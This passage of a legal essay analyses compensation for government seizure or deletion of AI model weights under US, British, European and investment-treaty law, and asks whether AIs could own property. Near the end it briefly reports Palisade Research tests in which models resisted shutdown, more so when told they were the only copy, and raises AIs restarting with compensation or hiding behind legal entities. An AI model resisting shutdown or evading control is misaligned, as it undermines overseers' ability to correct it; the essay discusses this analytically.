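The remaining compulsory powers are in Title I. Officials used one of them, the power over contracts, during the pandemic, for instance to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489.4 million, as Levin recounts. General Motors kept its factory. Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence.

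The power to allocate is broader, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, according to the former judge James Baker, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Read literally, the power could let a president reserve half of a cloud company's chips for the military. If the government then paid less than the capacity was worth, the company would have a credible takings claim for the difference.

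Before using the Defense Production Act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, a requirement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The requirement fits chips far better than model weights, because a company can copy its weights in minutes, while the computing capacity to run them is scarce.

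The Act may not last in its present form. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft of a stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit Title I to declared emergencies. That limit is weaker than it sounds because a president can declare a national emergency himself.

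#### The threat against Anthropic

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the military's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat the same day, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Hegseth wanted all the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use."

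Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on which of two things the Pentagon was demanding. It may have wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms, and rely on the Act's broad language about the conditions on which a president may allocate services. Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question close, but thinks the statute's breadth may favour the government.

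The more drastic demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. That looks much more like making a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly authorize a president to require one. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, told reporters that either demand would be "without precedent" under the Act. In AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), he says that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

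No court had to decide any of this. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and a formal designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued over the designation, which it says cost it billions of dollars in business. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

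If the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to supply Claude, it would have been using the company's property and would have had to pay for it, as in *Russell*. It instead decided to stop buying from Anthropic, which takes nothing the company owns, because no business has a property right in future government contracts. A takings claim for the lost sales would very probably fail, even if they were worth billions.

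### The same facts in Burma

In March 1942, about ten weeks after the demolition in Manila, Japanese troops were approaching Rangoon. The British commander ordered his forces to destroy the Burmah Oil Company's installations so that the Japanese could not use them. The company was Scottish and sued the Crown in Scotland after the war. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* in April 1964. Lawyers usually cite the case by the 1965 date of the published report.

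The company won by three votes to two. All five Law Lords agreed that the demolition was lawful under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without any statute. The majority held that when the Crown uses the prerogative to take or destroy a subject's property in war, it must normally pay. They made an exception for "battle damage", such as a house hit by shells during the fighting, but it did not cover a demolition that officers had planned in advance to deny supplies to the enemy. This is close to Vattel's distinction between precaution and accident. The Army's deliberation, which Vinson had treated as irrelevant, was a large part of the majority's reason for requiring payment.

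Viscount Radcliffe and Lord Hodson dissented because they didn't think the older authorities established a legal right to payment. Those authorities were thin, since for centuries governments had mostly dealt with war losses through special schemes or voluntary payments.

The company never collected, because the War Damage Act 1965 abolished any common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The Act applied to past as well as future destruction, inside or outside the United Kingdom, and required courts to dismiss cases that had already begun.

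Ministers had warned the company before the ruling that they would legislate if they lost. They argued that millions of people had suffered in the war and received only what the country could afford, so it would be unfair to pay one group of oil companies in full. This is a good argument for limiting everyone's compensation, but a weaker one for changing the law against a single claimant after the highest court has ruled in its favour, as critics in both Houses of Parliament said.

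Congress could not have done the same to Caltex if Caltex had won, because an ordinary statute can't cancel or reduce a debt that the Constitution imposes. That may be one reason for American judges to be wary of recognising such debts. The British judges could recognise a right to compensation and leave Parliament to decide what the country could afford.

The War Damage Act covers only damage and destruction, not property that the Crown takes for use, so British law ended up close to *Caltex*, though less directly.

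### Deleting the weights, or using them

Suppose the United States is at war and enemy hackers have broken into an AI company's network. They are a few hours from copying the weights of its best model. Army engineers can't remove the hackers in time, so they delete every copy of the weights on the network.

The government would rely on *Caltex*, which at first seems to fit very well. The weights had become what Vinson called "a potential weapon of great significance to the invader", the danger was hours away, and the Army gained nothing from the deletion except keeping them from the enemy. If Congress had authorised deletions of this kind, the company would probably lose its claim for compensation.

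The owner's lawyers could raise two objections. First, Manila was a battlefield, and it is unclear whether a data centre in Oregon becomes one because foreign hackers have broken into its computers. If it doesn't, *Youngstown* applies and the Army needs a statute. Second, states routinely spy on each other's companies without being at war. In peacetime the government would have to rely instead on public necessity and, under *TrinCo*, prove that there was an emergency.

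Now suppose there are no hackers, and the Army copies the weights onto its own servers and uses the model to plan operations. The Army is using the model as it used Russell's steamboats, so the government owes compensation. As in *Monsanto*, the company still has its own copy, which would reduce the loss but probably wouldn't defeat the claim.

The government could also do both by moving a copy to a secure military site, deleting the company's copies to keep them from the hackers, and then running the copy it had saved. A court should treat this as a requisition, even though it looks like destruction to the company, because the Army has acquired a working model. Otherwise, the Army could avoid paying for any model by copying it and deleting the original. If the Army kept its copy sealed and returned it after the war, the case would be closer to a temporary seizure, and the company might get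 back a model that nobody wanted any more.

### Does the distinction work for things that can be copied?

Vinson's argument about timing depends on the fact that the companies and the Japanese army could not both have the oil terminals. If the U.S. Army had done nothing, the owners would have lost them anyway.

Destroying model weights can cost their owner much more than letting an enemy steal them, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion while only its owner has it, and $6 billion once a foreign government has it too, because some customers will switch to a cheap imitation. If the Army does nothing, the theft costs the company $4 billion. If the Army deletes every copy, the company loses all $10 billion, including $6 billion that it would have kept after the theft. In Manila, the owners lost almost nothing beyond what the enemy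 would have taken anyway, which is why the result there seems tolerable.

The government could answer that the company should have kept a backup. If there is a copy on a disconnected drive in a vault, the engineers can wipe the network and the company can restore its model a week later. But then the Army has no good reason to destroy the vault copy as well, because the enemy isn't about to capture it. A deletion that stays within the reasoning of *Caltex* will therefore often cost the owner little. The hard case is a company whose copies were all exposed, because it would bear an enormous loss, partly through its own carelessness.

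Copying also makes the rule seem backwards. The government has to pay when the Army copies the weights for its own use, which leaves the company with its product and most of its business, but it may owe nothing when the Army deletes them and the company loses everything. The old cases were somewhat odd in the same way, but a man whose steamboat was away carrying troops had at least lost the use of it for months. The rule gives the government a financial reason to delete models instead of copying them. That probably wouldn't affect how it treats a model its generals want, but it might well affect how it treats one they have no use for.

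The distinction between requisition and destruction still has some justification. An army that runs a company's model is getting a service it would otherwise have to buy, and making it pay stops it from treating AI companies as free suppliers. A court can also use the price of a licence as a starting point for setting compensation, although wartime prices raise problems of their own. Destruction gives the army no comparable service, and a big war destroys far more than any treasury could pay for. But like the British ministers' argument, this supports limiting payments for war losses in general, and doesn't explain why the owner of a deleted model should get nothing while the owner of a borrowed one is paid in full.

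A more sensible test for weights would compensate the owner only for losses that the enemy would not have caused anyway. Under this test, the oil companies would have received very little, which is consistent with the result in *Caltex*, but the AI company in the example would receive $6 billion. The test would also make Douglas's principle less expensive than it sounds, because the government would pay only for the part of the loss that the Army added. No court has adopted this test. A judge could start from Vinson's own statement that each case depends on its facts, and could add that he never had to consider property that two sides could hold at once.

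## Do European and international law draw the line in the same place?

European human rights law and investment treaties also distinguish between taking property and regulating it, and under both a state can often ban something dangerous without paying. They differ from American law most in the remedy. The European Court of Human Rights can accept a payment well below market value as fair, while American judges mostly choose between fair market value and nothing. A foreign owner may also have a claim under an investment treaty. A state can't cancel that claim by changing its own law, which is how Britain cancelled the compensation owed after *Burmah Oil*.

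### Deprivation and control of use

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty among 46 European states, including the United Kingdom. People and companies can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once they have tried the national courts. Article 1 of Protocol 1, a later addition, protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. A state may deprive someone of possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. It may also pass the laws it considers necessary to control how people use property.

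Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights has read a duty to pay into it. If a state deprives an owner of property, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. If it only controls how the property is used, a lack of payment is just one factor in the Court's assessment. The *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a summary of the case law by the Court's staff, classifies frozen bank accounts, revoked licences and most forfeitures as control of use, even though an owner who forfeits property loses it for good.

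Classification still matters less than in American law, because in both categories the Court asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. This test comes from *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). The city of Stockholm had permits to expropriate two properties, and their owners could not build on them in the meantime. The city never used either permit, though one lasted 23 years. The Court found no deprivation, because the owners could still occupy and sell their buildings. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Sweden had violated Article 1, because the owners had borne "an individual and excessive burden" with no way to get the period shortened or to claim compensation.

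The test can protect owners who would get no compensation under American law. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), the authorities kept a man's server for about seven and a half months while they investigated other people. The Court found a violation, partly because the authorities could have copied the data and returned the server. In *AmeriSource*, an American company that was just as innocent received nothing for its expired medicines.

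### Infected cattle and banned handguns

The Court gives states much more freedom when property is dangerous, especially if the owner has made the danger worse. In *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes c. Belgique* (2019), Belgian vets had ordered the slaughter of 253 cattle because of brucellosis, a disease that people can also catch. Belgium normally compensated farmers for such losses but paid nothing to those who broke the health rules. Bio d'Ardennes had failed to report a series of aborted calves, a warning sign of the disease. After the first slaughter, it moved 76 new animals onto the infected farm overnight, before inspectors had cleared the site.

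The company put its loss at about €275,000 and argued that Belgium should have reduced the compensation instead of refusing it entirely. The Court treated the slaughter as a control of the use of property and found no excessive burden on the company. The Belgian government had pointed out that the company could still sell the meat, and that a farmer who followed the rules would have recovered up to 85% of the animals' replacement value.

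A legislature could copy this arrangement for AI. It could give companies a reason to report dangerous test results by promising compensation for deleted model weights only to those that had reported promptly. The American cases about nuisances and infected property give owners much less reason to come forward, since even an owner who reports a public hazard may get nothing.

The Court also gives little protection to profits a company hasn't yet earned. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a Scottish school in 1996, Parliament banned handguns. A wholesaler received £890,000 for its stock and related equipment, but wanted more for damage to its business. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the Court ruled the complaint inadmissible. It held that future income isn't a possession until the company has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.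 Goodwill, roughly the value of a firm's reputation and customers, can be a possession. But the Court also considered that Britain had regulated guns since 1920, that handguns had made up only 30% of the wholesaler's sales, and that the wholesaler still had its premises.

Most of a leading AI model's value lies in what it may earn over the next few years, so this rule could remove a large part of an AI company's claim. The company could reply that it had little warning of a ban, because AI has no long history of regulation, and that the banned model was nearly its whole business.

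### How far below market value can a state go?

The leading case on partial payment is *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986). Trustees of the Duke of Westminster's family owned about 2,000 houses in Belgravia, an expensive part of London. A 1967 law let tenants with long leases at low rents buy the property outright, even if the landlord objected. Under the original terms, a tenant paid roughly the value of the land and nothing for the house. Parliament reasoned that tenants and their predecessors had already paid for the building through the price of the lease and decades of repairs.

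The trustees complained about 80 of these sales and lost. The Court held that Article 1 doesn't guarantee full compensation in all circumstances, and that economic reform or greater social justice may justify paying less. It would overrule Parliament's terms only if they fell outside states' wide discretion in such matters.

A European parliament that wanted half the stock of its AI companies could adapt this argument. Senator Sanders's claim that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge resembles the claim that tenants had already paid for the bricks. The parliament would still normally have to pay the shareholders something, and it would have to explain how it calculated the public's contribution.

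Later cases show that adequate compensation can be below or above market value. In *Vistiņš and Perepjolkins v. Latvia* (2012), the Court accepted that Latvia could pay much less than market value for land in the port of Riga, partly because the owners had not invested in it, but found that the actual payment was too low. In *Osmanyan and Amiraghyan v. Armenia* (2018), a family lost its farmland to a copper mine. The family was offered about €470, the estimated market value plus 15%. The Court held that this might not be enough, because the family had lived off the land and nobody had considered how losing it would affect them. An American court would normally have awarded only market value.

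#### A forced sale for national security

Flexible compensation doesn't always help owners, as an English case shows. In January 2021 an investment group founded by Russian businessmen bought a dormant company for £100, after an official told the group that she "could not imagine" the government intervening. The group renamed the company Upp and began building a broadband network in the east of England. In December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ministers ordered the group to sell Upp because the Russian state might put pressure on the founders. The group had invested £143.7 million by the time of the sale. Bidders knew that it had to sell, and it accepted an offer that it considered far below Upp's true value.

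In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled that the government owed no compensation beyond the sale price. The judges were willing to assume that the order to sell was a deprivation of property, but held that it was still proportionate. The group had been able to choose among acceptable buyers and keep the proceeds, and no Strasbourg judgment had required a state to make up the loss on a forced sale.

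The group's best argument was that paying it in full would not have undermined the purpose of the order. Full compensation would defeat an order meant to redistribute wealth, but Britain would have been just as safe from Russian influence if it had paid the group the difference. The judges relied mainly on Parliament's wide discretion over national security. They also worried that calculating fair market value could delay an urgent sale. That is a weak reason, because a court can value a company after the sale, as American courts regularly do after a taking.

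### When does a regulation expropriate a foreign investor?

In *James*, the Court held that the Convention's reference to international law applies the international rules on expropriation to foreign owners but not to a state's own citizens. It reasoned that foreigners are more vulnerable because they usually have no vote on the laws that affect them. Investment treaties go further. In a typical treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors and let them bring claims before arbitrators instead of relying on the host state's courts.

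Investment treaties usually allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination and on payment of "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, which normally means fair market value. They also cover indirect expropriation, where a state leaves the investor with legal title but destroys most of the investment's value. The main defence is the police-powers doctrine, under which a state that regulates in good faith for the public welfare has not expropriated anything. Arbitrators don't have to follow earlier awards, and they have applied the doctrine in different ways.

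*Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) concerned a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo that a Spanish company had bought. Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit after local protests, and the site had to close. The arbitrators borrowed the European Court of Human Rights' approach and compared the burden on the investor with the public aim. They found that the company's breaches of its permit were minor, that the site posed no serious threat to health, and that the agency had mostly responded to political pressure. They held that Mexico had expropriated the landfill and awarded the company about $5.5 million plus interest, compared with the $52 million it had asked for.

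*Methanex v. United States* (2005) was much more favourable to regulators. California had banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was contaminating drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of MTBE's ingredients, claimed about $970 million. The arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction over most of the dispute, but also rejected the claim on its merits. They said that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, isn't an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. As in *Monsanto*, a great deal depended on what the government had promised. The arbitrators didn't weigh the size of the loss against the benefit of the ban.

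A state can owe an investor compensation even if it has not expropriated anything. In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the Czech central bank took control of a failing bank, which was sold to a competitor within days. Saluka, a Dutch company that held a large share of the failed bank, lost its investment. The arbitrators accepted that the intervention was lawful regulation and not expropriation. But they found that the government had broken a separate treaty promise to treat investors fairly and equitably, because it had earlier helped other large banks with the same bad-debt problem while refusing comparable help to this one.

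The most cautious version of the doctrine comes from *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packets and allowed only one variety of each brand, so the company withdrew several products. The arbitrators rejected its claim for about $22 million and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. They held that the business had kept enough of its value, and that the rules were in any case a valid use of the police power because Uruguay had acted in good faith, proportionately and without discrimination. One arbitrator dissented in part because he thought the single-variety rule was arbitrary.

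*Philip Morris* is a better guide than *Methanex* for AI. Under the *Methanex* rule, a government could close a multibillion-dollar facility to remove a trivial risk, as long as it followed the right procedure and had made no promises. But even under *Philip Morris*, arbitrators consider proportionality only when deciding whether the state has expropriated the investment. If it has, they usually award full market value. On this point, investment law is closer to the Takings Clause than to the European Convention.

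### Necessity and Argentina's crisis

A state that has broken a treaty can plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). Courts and arbitrators widely treat the rule on necessity as binding custom, although the Articles are not a treaty.

Article 25 allows a plea of necessity only if the state's act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community. The plea also fails if the treaty rules it out or the state contributed to the emergency.

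A distant danger can count as "imminent", but the state needs good evidence of it. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia because it feared environmental damage. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that a long-term peril could be imminent if it was certain enough, but that Hungary had not shown this and had other ways to respond. A government that closed a data centre because of a disputed forecast about future AI systems would probably fail for the same reasons.

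A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation. Under Article 27, it must comply with its obligations again once the necessity ends, and the article leaves open whether the state must compensate for losses in the meantime. The American doctrine of public necessity traditionally goes further and defeats the owner's claim to compensation.

Argentina's response to its economic collapse in late 2001 tested these rules. To attract investment, Argentina had let gas companies set their prices in dollars and raise them with US inflation. In January 2002, an emergency law converted those prices at one peso to the dollar, shortly before the peso lost most of its value. American investors brought claims under the same US-Argentina treaty, but the outcomes differed.

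In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators found that Argentina had not expropriated CMS's stake of nearly 30% in a gas transport company, but held that it had treated CMS unfairly. They rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because the economic crisis, though severe, fell short of total collapse, Argentina had other options, and its own policies had contributed to the crisis. They awarded CMS $133.2 million and added that Argentina might have owed compensation even if the plea had succeeded.

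The arbitrators in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) also found unfair treatment, but excused Argentina from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003. They pointed to mass unemployment, deadly riots and a rapid succession of presidents, and thought the government had needed to act across the whole economy. They relied mainly on a treaty clause allowing measures necessary for public order and essential security, and used Article 25 as support. The investors bore their own losses for those 17 months. The arbitrators later awarded them $57.4 million for losses outside that period.

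Francisco Rezek, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, sat on both panels, so who was judging doesn't fully explain the difference. A review committee later criticised the *CMS* arbitrators for treating the treaty's security clause as if it had the same conditions as Article 25, but had no power to overturn the award for that error. *LG&E* is more convincing on the clause, since the two states had agreed to it separately from Article 25, but less so on Article 25 itself, because the arbitrators never seriously examined whether Argentina could have protected its economy with a less harmful measure.

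### Closing a foreign-owned data centre

Suppose a foreign company owns a data centre worth $5 billion, mostly because of one very capable model it runs there. Government tests, confirmed by outside experts, show that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The government orders the company to permanently stop running the model. The company has broken no rules. It could sell the buildings and chips for $2 billion.

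In the United States, the company's nationality would not prevent it from suing. The Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that the Takings Clause covers foreigners from friendly countries. But the company still has $2 billion of property, so it would probably have to rely on *Penn Central* and would probably get nothing. If a judge did find a taking, the company could claim the whole $3 billion difference.

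A European court would probably call the order a control of use and might require no payment, particularly if the law had warned companies that such an order was possible. But if the government had singled out one careful company and offered it no help, the court could find the burden excessive. The state might then satisfy Article 1 by paying far less than $3 billion, especially since much of that sum represents future income. A judge who sympathises with the company could therefore award it something without awarding it billions. Neither side could predict the amount, though, and *L1T* suggests that judges would mostly defer to the government on security.

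Arbitrators who followed *Philip Morris* would probably award nothing, because the danger was real and the order dealt with it directly. But the company might win full compensation if the government had attracted it with a written promise that it could run the model for ten years, or if the government let a domestic rival keep running an equally dangerous one.

Necessity would be a poor fallback for the government, which would have to show that shutting down the model was the only way to avert the danger. The company would propose alternatives, such as blocking all questions about biology or serving only vetted customers. If regulators had approved the model a year earlier after careless tests, the company would also argue that the state had contributed to the emergency. If engineers found a reliable way to remove the dangerous ability after eight months, the plea would cover only those eight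 months, and the government would then have to let the model run again or answer for later losses.

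## Who would be paid, the company or the AI?

Under current law, the company would be paid, because the AI is its property and can't own anything. If legislatures let AIs hold assets, the cases on corporations and foreign owners suggest that the Takings Clause would protect those assets too.

Suppose a company builds an AI agent that runs a freight-booking business with $40 million in the bank. The government decides that the agent is dangerous, deletes its weights and transfers the $40 million to the Treasury. Today any claim for compensation, for the weights or the money, would belong to the company. If the law let the AI own the money, the company could claim only for the weights, and somebody would have to claim the $40 million on behalf of an AI that no longer runs.

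### What makes someone an owner?

The Takings Clause protects "private property" but doesn't specify whose. The due process guarantee just before it protects any "person", so a lawyer for an AI could argue that a takings claimant doesn't have to be a person. Even if that argument succeeded, the law would still have to recognise the AI as an owner.

An owner doesn't need a body or feelings. Corporations have neither, and they exist only because statutes let people create them. But those statutes also let corporations own property, so the Takings Clause protects it, which is why Monsanto and the Pewee coal company could sue. No statute gives an AI the same ability to own property.

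The rule that friendly foreigners can also claim compensation comes from *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). A Russian company had acquired contracts for two ships under construction in the United States. The US government requisitioned the contracts for the war in August 1917. It later set the compensation at $1,412,532.35, but the company valued the contracts at $4 million and sued. By then the Bolsheviks had taken power. The Court of Claims dismissed the suit because a statute let foreigners sue there only if their own government gave Americans the same right, and the United States didn't recognise any Russian government.

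The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Hughes called the company an "alien friend", meaning a foreigner whose country is not at war with the United States. He held that its right to compensation didn't depend on how Russia treated American property. That right arose when the government took the contracts, so a later revolution couldn't end it.

Hughes also noted that no legislation had prevented the company from acquiring the contracts. If a foreign country made an AI a legal person, and the AI bought a data centre in Ohio, it could argue that it was an alien friend too. But Congress could probably block that claim by prohibiting AIs from owning property before any of them acquired it. In 1923 the Court let Washington State stop Japanese immigrants from owning land. Few people would defend that law now, but a ban on AIs owning property would face fewer objections, because AIs have no established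 right to equal treatment.

### Is a hostile AI an enemy?

Enemy owners get no such protection. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, an official called the Alien Property Custodian took over enemy property in the United States. He sold thousands of German patents to an American foundation, and the government later sued to undo the sale, partly because of the low price. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld the sale and said the Constitution doesn't forbid confiscating enemy property.

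The Custodian's powers later extended to friendly foreigners. In *Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark* (1947), he had taken shares registered in the name of a friendly foreigner. The Supreme Court allowed this but said that the Constitution guarantees friendly foreigners compensation, and that it had to assume the government would pay. Whether an owner was a friend or an enemy therefore affected the compensation owed more than the government's power to seize the property.

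A government lawyer might argue that an AI attacking American computers is an enemy, so the government can keep everything the AI owns. The AI's lawyer would reply that Congress hasn't declared war on anyone, and that the AI is at worst a friendly foreigner accused of a crime.

Neither "enemy" nor "friend" fits an AI well, because the law classifies foreigners mainly by their country's relations with the United States, not by their own conduct. In 1918, for example, even a harmless shopkeeper in Berlin was an enemy. An AI has no country, and one built in California isn't foreign in any ordinary sense. If an AI commits crimes, forfeiture fits better than the enemy label, which would let the government take honest earnings too. The label makes more sense for an AI that a hostile state owns and uses in a war, but then the state is the enemy and the AI is its property.

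A hostile AI could also shield its property by holding it through a company. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that an American corporation's property was not enemy property under the 1917 Act, even though an enemy owned all the corporation's stock. Congress gave the government wider powers over foreign interests in 1941. A law aimed at hostile AIs would likewise have to cover companies they control as well as companies they own.

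### Trusts and companies that hold money for an AI

A trust is probably the simplest way to set money aside for an AI without letting it own anything. A trustee, who must be a person or a company, holds legal title to the money and has to use it as the trust document directs. Trusts normally need a beneficiary who can sue a dishonest trustee, which an AI can't do. But US states already make an exception for pets, so an owner can leave money for a dog's care and name someone to enforce the trust. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, also allows trusts for other private purposes but limits their enforcement to 21 years.

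If the government seized $40 million from such a trust, the trustee would sue, and any compensation would go back into the trust. A pet trust ends when the animal dies, and whatever is left usually goes to the person who set it up or that person's heirs. If the same rule applied when an AI was deleted, and its developer had set up the trust, the developer would get the $40 million unless the trust document named someone else.

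A company could hold the money instead. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that algorithms can already lawfully control American limited liability companies and most kinds of legal entity in other countries. Ordinary corporations are harder to use because Delaware, for example, requires human directors. Either kind of company would be the claimant, but its owners could pay the compensation out to themselves unless the company's rules prevented it.

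#### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new type of company, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public register would list its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was recorded there.

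The A-corp is mainly meant to address liability. When an AI causes harm, the victim needs to know which AI did it, which is hard to establish when one agent can start seventeen copies of itself, hire other companies' models and shut them all down within the hour. The A-corp avoids the question of how many AIs there are. Its human owner would give a managing AI a secret cryptographic key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the A-corp's act, whoever signed it. The manager could issue weaker credentials to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the credential against the register and wouldn't need to know whether it dealt with the same copy yesterday.

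Seventeen copies working under one key would legally be one owner, while two identical copies running separate A-corps would be two. An AI outside an A-corp would have no legal identity.

If the government took an A-corp's money, the A-corp would receive the compensation. Its AI managers could spend it, but the human owner could also withdraw it. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They think the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the AIs use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. But the AIs would have no legal right to that salary, so an A-corp doesn't give AIs property in the full sense.

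The A-corp usually wouldn't own its manager's weights either. If the government deleted the model, the developer would have the claim for the weights. The A-corp would keep its money but lose its manager, and it would probably have to bear that loss itself, like the buyer in *Omnia* whose steel the government requisitioned.

#### Delaware's proposed test

Delaware may try something similar. In *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, the Delaware House of Representatives would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage it, and it would have exactly one owner, called its member. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, AICs would operate only in a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. (Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project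 with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.)

The Delaware bill was still a proposal in November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described how it would work. On October 26, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the bill, according to *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026).

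The draft gives the state strong powers to stop an AIC. Applicants must swear that they can terminate the AI. The official in charge can order an AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the law or doing something "contrary to public policy" or harmful to the state. The member can appeal only to the committee that runs the trial.

If Delaware closed an AIC under these rules, the AIC would have a weak takings claim for its lost business. Its member joined the trial knowing the terms, so, as in *Monsanto*, it would be hard to show a reasonable expectation of better treatment. However, the member would have a strong takings claim if Delaware kept the cash left after the AIC's debts were paid without proving a breach of the law, because that money normally goes to a company's owners when it dissolves.

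### Who sues once the AI is off?

If a company owns the assets, it can still sue after its AI manager stops running. Under the Delaware draft, the member takes over and has 30 days to appoint another AI. An A-corp's human owner could presumably give a key to a new manager.

The government raised a similar problem in *Russian Volunteer Fleet*, suggesting that a company claiming to be a Soviet citizen might not legally exist and that the people running the lawsuit might lack the company's authority. But it accepted that a court couldn't presume, without proof, that a company that had existed under the tsar no longer existed. A court could reasonably take the same view of a company whose AI manager the government had just switched off.

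An AI that owned money in its own name would be in a worse position. Executors can bring claims for people who have died, and guardians for people who can't manage their own affairs. Delaware gives a dissolved corporation three years to finish its lawsuits. None of these rules covers an AI, so the statute that let it own property would have to name someone to act for it. An independent trustee would be a better choice than the developer, which might want the money for itself.

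Claims in the Court of Federal Claims normally expire after six years, but a person who was under a legal disability when the claim arose can sue within three years after the disability ends. If officials suspended an AI for seven years, its lawyer could argue that being switched off was a legal disability. It would be safer for the statute to let the trustee sue at once.

#### Is a surviving copy the same owner?

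Suppose officials delete every copy of the freight-booking AI in the United States, but one copy is still running on a server in Canada. A year later the developer releases a successor model. Both the Canadian copy and the successor claim the $40 million.

A rule that awarded the money to any AI with the same weights would favour the Canadian copy, along with a thousand other copies if somebody made them the day before the hearing. Copies with identical weights can also have different aims. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, which might compete for the same funds. Shared memories are no better as a test, because a copy can have those too.

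When two companies merge, the new company inherits their claims because a statute says so, not because it resembles them. Similarly, a copy or successor model should get the compensation only if the AI's registered rights have passed to it by some legal act, such as a transfer or a clause in a trust document, however closely it resembles the original.

A key makes it easy to tell who the claimant is, but the holder may be the wrong one to pay. Under the A-corp rules, an AI that misuses a broad credential still binds the company. If the Canadian copy holds the key and is as dangerous as the copies that officials deleted, the government would be paying $40 million to the system it had just tried to stop. A court could avoid this by having an independent person hold the money until the human owner cancels the old key and issues a new one.

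Payment to a copy might not matter to an AI facing deletion by officials, which would weaken the argument that secure property gives AIs a reason to cooperate. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's tests of how AI models respond to shutdown. Models that already resisted being turned off did so more when the prompt told them that this was their only copy and that it would never run again. This is some evidence that those models' behaviour depends on whether other copies survive, but it is far from showing that a model would accept deletion because a copy would be paid.

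*The Static Agent Assumption*, a self-published critique, objects that the A-corp wrongly treats AI agents as persistent and stable. This is a serious objection to the claim that A-corps would shape AIs' behaviour through rewards and penalties, but it matters much less for compensation, because the government needs only a registered owner whom it can pay.

### Should an AI be able to claim at all?

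The most obvious objection to paying the AI is that compensation would fund a system the government considers dangerous. A company that loses a model can spend the money on staff or dividends, but an AI might buy computing capacity and start again. LoPucki, writing long before today's AI agents, warns that legal entities would let algorithms hide what they are while they build up wealth and do harm. The entities could also move quickly to whichever country or state had the weakest rules.

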